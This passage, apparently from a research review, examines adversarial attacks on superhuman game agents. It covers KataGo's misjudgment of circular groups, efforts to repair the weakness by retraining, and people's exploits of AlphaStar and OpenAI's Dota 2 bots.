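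The attacks on the ants and Rubin's search agents, which failed or did less well, also involved victims of unknown strength, and researchers put far less effort into them than into attacking KataGo. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an attack that finds no weakness.

The missing experiment, training attackers against these agents, looks feasible. Training the Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours, and its developers have released the training code and a fast simulator. The main attack on KataGo used 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The same share for the Generals.io agent would be about 94 GPU-hours, or four days on a single GPU. For Ataraxos, whose self-play training used 16 GPUs for a week, it would be about 16 GPU-days, although simulating its search during the attack could take much more compute.

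## Why the Go programs misjudge circular groups

KataGo usually forecasts an almost certain win until just before the cyclic attacker captures KataGo's ring of stones. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's forecasts with the final results and found that, in games the attacker won, the forecasts were much less accurate than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. The attacker's forecasts were less confident and changed more slowly.

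How far the Go results generalise depends on what causes this error. If it comes from one design choice these programs share, a different design might remove it. If it comes from the way neural networks learn about rare situations, other systems probably have similar weaknesses.

### The developer's explanation

KataGo uses a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition. Each layer combines the information at each point on the board with that of the points next to it, so information needs many layers to cross the board.

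KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that he thinks the network judges a group's safety by passing running totals of liberties along its stones. If a total of three arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four on to the west. Other totals travel in the opposite direction. In a group shaped like a line or a tree, each total reaches an end and every liberty is counted once, but in a ring the totals keep going round and the network counts the same liberties again.

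To illustrate how large the error could get, suppose a group has 20 stones and three liberties, each next to a different stone, and each layer moves the totals along by one stone. The table gives the sum of the totals arriving from both sides at a stone with no liberty of its own.

| Layers | 20 stones in an open chain | 20 stones in a ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 | 3 | 12 |
| 60 | 3 | 18 |

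The opponent needs only three moves to capture either group, but after 60 layers the ring appears to have 18 liberties.

To count correctly on a ring, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers often make the same mistake, writing procedures that work on trees but fail on loops because they don't mark where they have already been. The correct rule is harder to learn, takes up more of the network's capacity, and gives little advantage in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even then, he says in a post quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, the simple rule can be right by luck because the group often survives anyway. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common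 and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but keep the group inside it surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were inside or outside. He also used KataGo's ownership output, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, to see which groups the network treated as safe. In 2020 or 2021, before anyone had trained an attacker to exploit the weakness, he found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo.

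In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the network, so any account of its rule was guesswork. Wu agreed that the explanation was "not proven" but described an earlier experiment with networks too shallow for information to cross the whole board. In a large group with two eyes, these networks predicted that the stones near the eyes would survive, but their predictions were less confident for distant stones in the same group. This supports the idea that information about safety travels along the stones, though it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice on a ring.

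Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's code calculates liberty counts and gives them to the network as an input, because earlier programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured. This makes the simplest version of Wu's account less likely, since the network doesn't have to work out the current number of liberties. If it does count something twice, this is more likely to be eyes, or liberties the group could gain later. Wu is more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason for the weakness, even if he has some details wrong.

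### Differences inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on, in pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a group that formed a ring. In the other, they broke the ring or left it incomplete by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone a single space. These edits did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, and they changed the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

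Each layer the researchers examined has many channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed strongly across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand and in one from a real game. They also differed, but less strongly, in a pair where the ring was safe. As a check, the researchers made a similar edit to a group whose ring was already broken, and these channels did not stand out.

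The same channels also changed after Wu added circular positions to KataGo's training. The researchers compared nine versions of the network, saved at roughly equal intervals. The two versions that had trained on circular positions differed much more from the attacked network than the others did, so ordinary further training probably doesn't explain the change.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody altered the channels to see whether KataGo's forecast improved. The network evaluates the two positions very differently, so channels that only carry its evaluation to later layers would also differ. The error may also arise earlier. The versions trained on circular positions begin to differ sharply from the others around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may not contain the root cause. A direct test would be to copy the channels' values from the broken-ring position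 into the network while it evaluates the ring. If the forecast became correct, the channels would be part of the cause.

Even that result would not confirm that the network counts anything twice, because a network that recognised rings and wrongly treated them as safe could produce the same pattern.

### A Go program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the error by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and a single layer can pass information between any two patches. The program trained for 563 GPU-days on only its own games, so it couldn't have copied the error from KataGo.

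The program reached about the level of the best human players. At 32,768 visits per move, its estimated rating is 3,863, just below the highest human rating on record, 3,877. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The cyclic attack still worked against the vision transformer program. After further training against this program, the attacker won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The original attacker, with no extra training, still won 2.5% at 512 visits, even though it plays so badly that amateurs beat it. *Vision transformer*, the project's page about the experiment, describes a typical loss. The attacker built a small group in the centre by move 49, and the program completed a ring around it at move 248. By move 283 the program could no longer save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, the expert player who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer at 65,536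 visits and found this attack the easiest of those he reproduced in that study.

Retraining the attacker took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, on top of the 2,223 GPU-days used for the original attacker. The 78% win rate shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that an attacker could find it from scratch with little compute. Pelrine's win is better evidence that the weakness is easy to exploit once people know about it.

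The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to analyse a ring spread across a large board. If so, it should do better on smaller boards, but Tseng and colleagues found that it was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board. They also built an 11×11 position that Black should win, yet with 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%. More search corrected this particular error, with the estimate for the original position falling to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

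Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as their transformer for comparison. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger, but the convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play. Tseng and colleagues think transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

These results show that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. They are weaker evidence against Wu's double-counting rule, because a transformer could also learn to add up information from different parts of a group without tracking what it had already counted. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness instead. When a program's opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, the program may explore little, so both copies can settle on a rule that fails on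 circular groups.

### Networks trained on human games

Self-play isn't necessary for this error either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, one convolutional and the other a mix of convolutional and transformer layers. They then tested both against the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, playing 30 games from each.

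The convolutional network lost 70% of these games, although it had never learned from self-play. The mixed network lost only 24% and was much better at predicting who would own the stones in the ring. The choice of network therefore seems to matter, even if convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness.

| Network | Training games | Attacker | Program's losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional (KataGo, 4,096 visits) | Self-play | Trained against KataGo | 97% |
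| Transformer (65,536 visits) | Self-play | Retrained against the transformer | 78% |
| Convolutional | Human games | Original, starting from a ring | 70% |
| Mixed | Human games | Original, starting from a ring | 24% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so it may be more vulnerable than its 24% loss rate indicates. The mixed network was also the stronger player in ordinary games, which may explain part of its advantage.

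Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so scarce data could explain the failures under both kinds of training. The transformer's one loss to a professional also suggests this explanation. Ryan Li beat it after playing the "Flying Dagger", a very complicated opening sequence that early versions of KataGo, a different kind of network, also handled badly. Wu had largely fixed the problem in KataGo by adding positions from this opening to its training, but the transformer's training did not include them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a specialised Go solver misjudged rare patterns.

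Large groups may also be difficult to judge, whatever their shape. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language-based Go model on whether a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty, and the model's accuracy fell as the groups got larger. The test did not examine circular groups separately, so it does not show whether a circular shape adds to the difficulty.

### Mistakes without an attacker

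KataGo also makes mistakes in positions that no attacker has created. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that solves certain endgame puzzles exactly. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and the remaining areas don't affect each other, so the solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results.

The hardest set had 22 puzzles from a mathematics book on Go. White can win each of them by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. The researchers then made a larger, easier set by playing out some of the puzzles perfectly and using the positions along the way. KataGo played on from these positions against the solver, with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of the games.

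The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as the researchers raised the search limit from 100 visits to 102,400. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, it missed the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits. Husna and Müller think that the network has not learned the relative values of some very similar moves and often favors a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

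These mistakes confirm that KataGo is some way from perfect play, but they are much less serious than the misjudged rings. They matter only when the game is within about half a point, and an attacker would first have to keep the score that close against a superhuman opponent. KataGo can lose more than 80 points when a ring is captured, which is enough to overturn an enormous lead.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a larger error that doesn't involve a circular group. They built a position in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The position would not arise in a normal game, and an attacker might be unable to reach it.

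### Which causes remain possible

The remaining explanations are compatible with each other. Large rings may be too rare in the training games, and self-play may make this worse. Neural networks may tend to learn the simplest rule that fits nearly all their data, even after they have seen some exceptions. The type of network could affect how easily it learns a better rule. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described how these problems could combine. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then lose to rings in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second.

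To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary the network and its training independently. They could train convolutional, transformer and mixed networks by self-play, with rings rare for some programs and common for others. They could make rings more common by including games on a board whose opposite edges join, an idea that luigi passes on from another discussion. They could also train another group of programs against a varied population of opponents, with the number of rings matched to the self-play programs. They would then train a new attacker against each program, using the same amount of compute each time.

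If rarity is the main cause, programs trained on many circular groups should resist the new attackers, whichever network they use. If self-play is the main cause, programs trained against varied opponents should do better than self-play programs trained on just as many circular groups. If all of them still lose to kinds of circular group missing from their training, the cause is more likely to be how neural networks generalise.

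## Attempts to repair the Go programs

If the gap between average-case and worst-case performance is temporary, people who try to fix a known weakness should succeed, and new attacks should require steadily more resources. Wang and colleagues' original attack could not test these predictions, because nobody had tried to make KataGo robust.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go is an unusually good setting for trying to repair such weaknesses. The programs are far stronger than any human, opponents can only make legal moves, and the programs can become more robust without playing worse in ordinary games. The developers also know what the first attack looks like, and even a novice can learn to stop it by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

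"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" judges a repaired program by three standards. The program should be human-robust, meaning it makes no losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would reliably and deliberately avoid. (Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can save a ring by accident, but they stop doing this as they improve.) Training an attacker to beat the program should take a lot of compute. The program's win rate against the attacker should also rise quickly as it gets more search visits per move.

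The researchers play the program against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits, as a baseline for how quickly extra search should reduce an attacker's win rate. With enough extra search, the program beats this copy nearly every time. If an attacker keeps winning more often than the copy does, extra search corrects the program's weakness more slowly than it overcomes an ordinary opponent.

### Training on circular positions

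David Wu began the first repair in December 2022 by setting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo plays both sides, so one copy must defend a ring that the other can try to capture, and the result trains the value output on which groups were safe. Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added some of those, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

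The repair worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website. But after the researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired network, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

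Tseng and colleagues then attacked a network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One new attacker, which they kept updating against KataGo's latest networks, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect the repair narrowed the range of attacks that still worked.

### The gift attack

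Another attacker found a trick that doesn't involve a ring. Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to attack rings, to encourage it to explore. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and the researchers estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to one of its own, and the attacker captures both with a single stone. KataGo cannot recapture that stone because this would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone, and the rules forbid repeating a position. The attacker uses the delay to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life.

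*Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimates a 98% chance of winning. It first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless. At moves 344 and 366 it gives away stones in ways that revive dead stones in two parts of the board, and it loses by 10.5 points. The mistake is surprising because one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids.

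More search largely defeats the gift attack, whose win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had carried out the original cyclic attack by hand, used the gift attack to beat the network without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows, which is hard for a person to arrange.

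Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the repair probably didn't create the weakness. It had simply gone unnoticed.

### A larger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in over 200 games, and the updated cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

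The table shows the attacks on successive versions of KataGo. An attacker's compute includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of KataGo's training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
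| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Updated cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |

Between the first and last of these networks, KataGo's estimated training compute nearly doubled, from 21,681 to 41,511 GPU-days. The compute needed for a successful cyclic attack rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, so it didn't grow relative to KataGo's own training. Someone who already had the 2023 attacker needed only another 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's compute, to train the version with the larger ring. This is roughly what we should expect if the gap is lasting.

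However, the original attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo searched with ten million visits, while the larger-ring attacker won 56% against 65,536 visits. The difficulty of reliably beating KataGo at deep search has therefore probably increased more than one would infer from these percentages. It is unclear by how much, because the larger-ring attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

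The repairs also had mixed effects on human attackers. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the updated cyclic attack. He succeeded only after setting up the decisive move against the ring so that it also threatened something else. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Too many special cases

Wu thinks adding positions by hand fixes most known mistakes, but in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of circular positions it used to misjudge. But the outcome of a fight can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, and whether there is a ko. Three or four groups may be involved at once. These features combine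 in far too many ways to cover with examples, so the network will still misjudge some large rings. He says people can often understand the idea after a few examples.

Targeted training worked well on narrow problems in two of Wu's other projects. He trained KataGo for about a week on a famous position from an 18th-century problem collection, in which one player can capture a huge string of stones at any time but loses a crucial fight by doing so too early. Ordinary Go networks evaluate the position very badly, but the specialised network mostly reproduced the existing human analysis and found some strong new moves. Wu also trained KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* for several months on games that started from many different small-board positions. It became much stronger on that board, though he still finds many side lines where its evaluations are doubtful.

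A network can learn to play a rare kind of position if the developer knows to train on it and can produce enough examples, but an attacker needs to find only one kind that the developer missed.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the search for missing examples. Their method, iterated adversarial training, alternates between improving the attacker and improving the defender:

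1. It starts with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker.
2. It freezes the attacker and trains the defender until the defender's win rate stops rising. The defender plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, which preserves its general skill.
3. It freezes the improved defender and trains the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its compute budget.
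4. It returns to step 2 with the new attacker.

After nine rounds, the final defender was more robust but had lost some ordinary strength. It was 107 rating points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman. The original network won 66% of games between the two.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It could usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But defenders rarely won every game, even though the attackers play badly by normal standards, and defenders using only four visits remained vulnerable.

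The final attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers captured rings, but the stones inside the ring changed from round to round. One attacker built a very large group there, others set up ko fights, and the last used a small diamond of four stones. To a human these are minor variations, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others, but the defenders had to learn them more or less separately.

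Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had no access to the earlier defenders, so they were more like outsiders attacking a finished product.

| Attacker | Share of defender's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Stalling | 9% | 91% | 5% |

The atari attacker is named after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while encouraging the defender to form a ring held together by loose connections, which are normally very hard to cut. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the attacker threatens these connections from move 217. The defender protects them one by one, filling its own liberties each time, and loses the whole ring at move 223. The defender could instead have captured any of several attacking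 stones.

The stalling attacker passes for its first few moves, then builds a ring. It is unclear what passing achieves. Changing one KataGo setting defeats this attacker, but the researchers think training with that setting would have produced a different attack.

These attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the defender's 512, but they didn't need the extra search to win. The gift, atari and stalling attackers won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search at all, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

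### How much harder the attacks became

The results at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that repair can work. The original attacker used 10% as much training compute as KataGo and won 97% of games at this level of search. After the nine rounds, two outside attackers that used 5% and 9% as much won almost none. The atari attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, but then levelled off.

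A failure to find an attack could still be bad luck. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that also worked against deep search. The starting point seems to matter too, since a new attempt that started from KataGo's own network made no progress in 50 million training steps.

Experiments outside Go support this caution. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes six defended agents, each tested against 432 attackers trained with different settings. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another, so a serious test should tune the attack separately for every defence. In Go, where a single attack can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, nobody has tried anything close to 432 settings.

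The final iterated attacker also shows that the defender still has a weakness at deep search. Tseng and colleagues put the compute used to train this attacker at 26% of the defender's, considerably more than the original attack needed. Most of that compute went into the earlier rounds, though. The ninth round of attack training took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total. An outsider without the earlier attackers would presumably need more compute than that, but might also find a more direct method.

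The same attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo network, which had learned from hand-written positions instead. The two defences therefore left some of the same weakness in place, even though a person chose the examples for one and a program chose them for the other.

Neither defence succeeded by the three standards. Amateurs can almost always defend against each of these attacks, so the programs aren't human-robust. The attacks still took far less computation than training the program. Extra search worked against the gift and atari attacks, but the strongest cyclic attackers still did better than the 512-visit copy. Both defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

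### Why nine attacks were not enough

The main obstacle was the amount of compute needed to produce attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defenders. If an attack had needed no more compute than a defence, the same total would have been enough for about 86 rounds.

Training the defender takes little compute because it can learn from an opponent that already knows how to exploit it. In the first round, the defender's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days. The attacker has to discover a new plan, and its training games take more compute as the defender's search gets deeper. It can also learn the wrong strategy, as the gift attacker did when it began to drag games out to the move limit with ko fights during training. The researchers had to start counting such games as heavy losses.

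The shortage of compute also weakened the attacks. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attackers trained only against defenders that used at most 32 visits, and they did poorly against defenders that searched more. The next defender then trained against an opponent that posed little threat, and Tseng and colleagues question how useful this was.

The 18-to-1 ratio helps the defender if the developer can update the program after each new attack, because blocking the attack takes a small fraction of the resources the attacker used. But if the developer can't change the program after release, the attacker has the advantage, because the developer has to find many attacks in advance and the attacker needs to find only one more.

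### Proposed alternatives

Training could cover more attacks if each one took less computation to generate. Tseng and colleagues suggest doing this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the values inside the network directly instead of searching for moves that would disturb them. They also suggest looking for training methods that generalise better, so that a program that has seen a few kinds of ring can handle the rest. They did not test either idea in Go.

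Population methods train an agent against many different opponents, which might expose it to strategies like the cyclic attack during ordinary training. Results from other games are mixed. In *Street Fighter*, population methods barely reduced the win rate of newly trained exploiters. Lauffer and colleagues had more success in a small coin-collecting game. They trained agents against attackers that had to behave rationally, and these agents scored well even against new attackers trained to exploit them. Nobody has compared those agents with humans.

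Equilibrium methods are designed to find strategies that no opponent can exploit. They reduced exploitability to almost nothing in limit poker, and DeepMind used an approximate version for its Stratego program, DeepNash. Stratego's game tree is far larger than Go's, so size alone doesn't rule out using such a method for Go. But researchers have not yet shown that doing so would produce a Go program that can withstand a trained attacker.

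Another possible defence is to keep training the program while people use it. All the attacks described here rely on a victim that doesn't change, so the attacker can practise against the same weakness thousands of times. Continued training would remove that advantage, and the fact that blocking a known attack takes few resources suggests that the program could adapt quickly. It would still have to detect the attack, and it might lose several games first. KataGo's public training run already works a little like this, but Wu added the new positions by hand and the networks took months to learn from them.

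### KataGo in 2026

The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers also released the first of a series of larger and stronger networks, called b28. The researchers left this series out because they would have had to change their attack software to test it.

Updates on KataGo's training site show that the program has changed a great deal since then. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official version to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all previous models. On August 25 they uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. The site now lists a transformer as both the newest network and the strongest with a reliable rating. The developers think training problems are still holding the transformers back.

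Those ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to reduce rock-paper-scissors effects, but no opponent was trained specifically to exploit the network being tested, so the ratings measure average-case strength.

Nobody seems to have published a trained attack on the b28 networks or the new transformers, so their worst-case performance is unknown. Switching to transformers probably did not solve the problem by itself, because the cyclic attack also worked against Tseng and colleagues' transformer. However, that program was much weaker than the new ones and had never trained on circular positions.

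Testing the latest KataGo would require adapting the attack software to the new networks and training an attacker against them. In 2024, retraining an existing attacker to beat the newest network at the time in more than half of games took 293 GPU-days. If a similar effort failed now, it would be some evidence that KataGo has become harder to exploit, but confirming this would require a larger search for attacks.

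## Public matches in StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go

For several well-known agents, most of the public evidence about weaknesses comes from matches against people. Human opponents are realistic attackers because they have limited time, make only legal moves and have to work out their own plan. But the developer usually chooses the rules, the date and the version of the agent, and people are more likely to report a surprising win than a loss. Matches can therefore show that people can beat an agent, but not how often. To interpret a human win, we need to know the match conditions, how the person won and whether anyone could repeat it.

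### AlphaStar against professionals

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Players act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player controls one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against other agents.

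In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes conditions that helped it. A human has to move a camera around the map to see details, but this version did not. It also had looser limits on how often it could act, and it played only one race on one map. TLO wasn't playing the race he uses professionally.

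An early prototype that had to use a camera then lost a follow-up game to MaNa. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain how he won or report a rematch. He may have found a weakness or simply beaten an unfinished agent.

A later version of AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with a camera view and limits on its actions that a professional had approved. Its ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races placed it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. AlphaStar was extremely strong but not superhuman, as people sometimes describe it. Up to about 180 players on that server alone could have had higher ratings, and TLO's own rating of about 6,336 was higher than AlphaStar's with any race.

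The online games also gave opponents little chance to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar played anonymously, and the final version played only 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable the agent is when people play it repeatedly. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa says he can "still spot some of the system's weaknesses", but he may not have been able to use them to win.

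### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's training is more informative about robustness than its matches, because DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into it. The agents trained in a league that grew to almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies of earlier agents. Twelve agents kept learning, and they had three different roles:

- The three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. These were the agents that played on Battle.net.
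- The three main exploiters trained only against the main agents and their past versions. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the network that imitated humans.
- The six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The main agents played about a third of their games against each other and most of the rest against the league's frozen players. Ordinary fictitious self-play would choose these opponents at random, so a rare but effective exploiter would have little influence. AlphaStar's league instead chose each opponent with a probability proportional to

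(1 − w)^p,

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent, and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one it beats 90% of the time. An opponent it always beats never comes up.

Rock Paper Shotgun reports that AlphaStar learned to plug a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit, which Oriol Vinyals credited especially to the exploiters.

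The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. They also tested what happened without exploiters, in a shorter training run with one race on one map:

| Agents in the league | Main agents' Elo rating | League's score against other leagues |
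| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column is the expected result when each league plays its best mixture of agents, so other leagues can exploit a league with a low score. Removing both kinds of exploiter reduced this score from 62% to 6% and lowered the main agents' rating by 284 points.

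In a separate comparison, ordinary self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the mixed method that Vinyals and colleagues used for the main agents. But its win rate against the past version that was hardest to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixed method. An agent can therefore keep a high rating while forgetting how to beat some of its old opponents.

These are good reasons to train with exploiters, but they don't show that the finished agents were hard to exploit. The league score measures a whole population, whereas people on Battle.net faced a single agent for each race. Some of the opponents used to calculate the ratings also came from the full league, which may have favoured agents trained in it. A more direct test would be to train a new attacker against each finished agent. Researchers did this in *Street Fighter* and found that league training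 barely lowered the attacker's win rate.

### The one-against-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and can buy items that make it stronger. Both sides also have towers and a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. OpenAI began with a one-on-one version of the game. Its bot learned mostly by self-play, though OpenAI chose the sets of items it could buy.

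OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports the bot's results against leading players that August, around the time of The International, the game's annual championship. Successive versions won 27 of 30 games against six current or former professionals. One of these players, Sumail, lost 6–0 to the newest version and called it unbeatable, though he won two of three games against the version from the day before.

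The bot's other loss was to Pajkatt, who bought an item called a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to help restore his health. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI then added this choice of items to the bot's training.

OpenAI also let people at the championship play the bot. They played more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means they could, and found three methods that worked:

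- **Luring creeps.** The player repeatedly got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared. Dozens ended up following the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost its tower.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick kill, and the player then had to use the advantage to kill the bot once more.
- **An early burst of spells.** The player killed the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, and several highly rated players managed it.

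The first method is the most like the attacks on KataGo, since the player wins by doing something that makes little sense in an ordinary game. The third is closer to playing very well. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the games people won, and Irpan (2019) notes that the public played an older version of the bot. But people found these exploits within days and without training a program. Professionals had won only three of 30 games against the bot, so those results gave little indication that such exploits existed.

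### OpenAI Five and the public event

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game. In its first public games, in August 2018, it won two against a team in the top 0.05% of players but lost a third. The audience had deliberately given it a bad set of heroes for that game (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes two more losses later that month, to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese star players. Both games were close for at least the first 20 minutes.

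On April 13, 2019, after much more training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unusual line-up to exploit the agent's supposed difficulty with early ambushes and unpredictable play.

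Afterwards, OG's N0tail said the team would start winning more if it could play ten games, and would win "very very reliably" with 50. According to Irpan, N0tail also thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision (what each team can see of the map). OG never got 50 games, so his prediction is untested.

Five days later, OpenAI opened the agent to the public for an event called Arena, which it described as a test of how far people could exploit the agent or otherwise beat it reliably (OpenAI, 2019). Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42 games.

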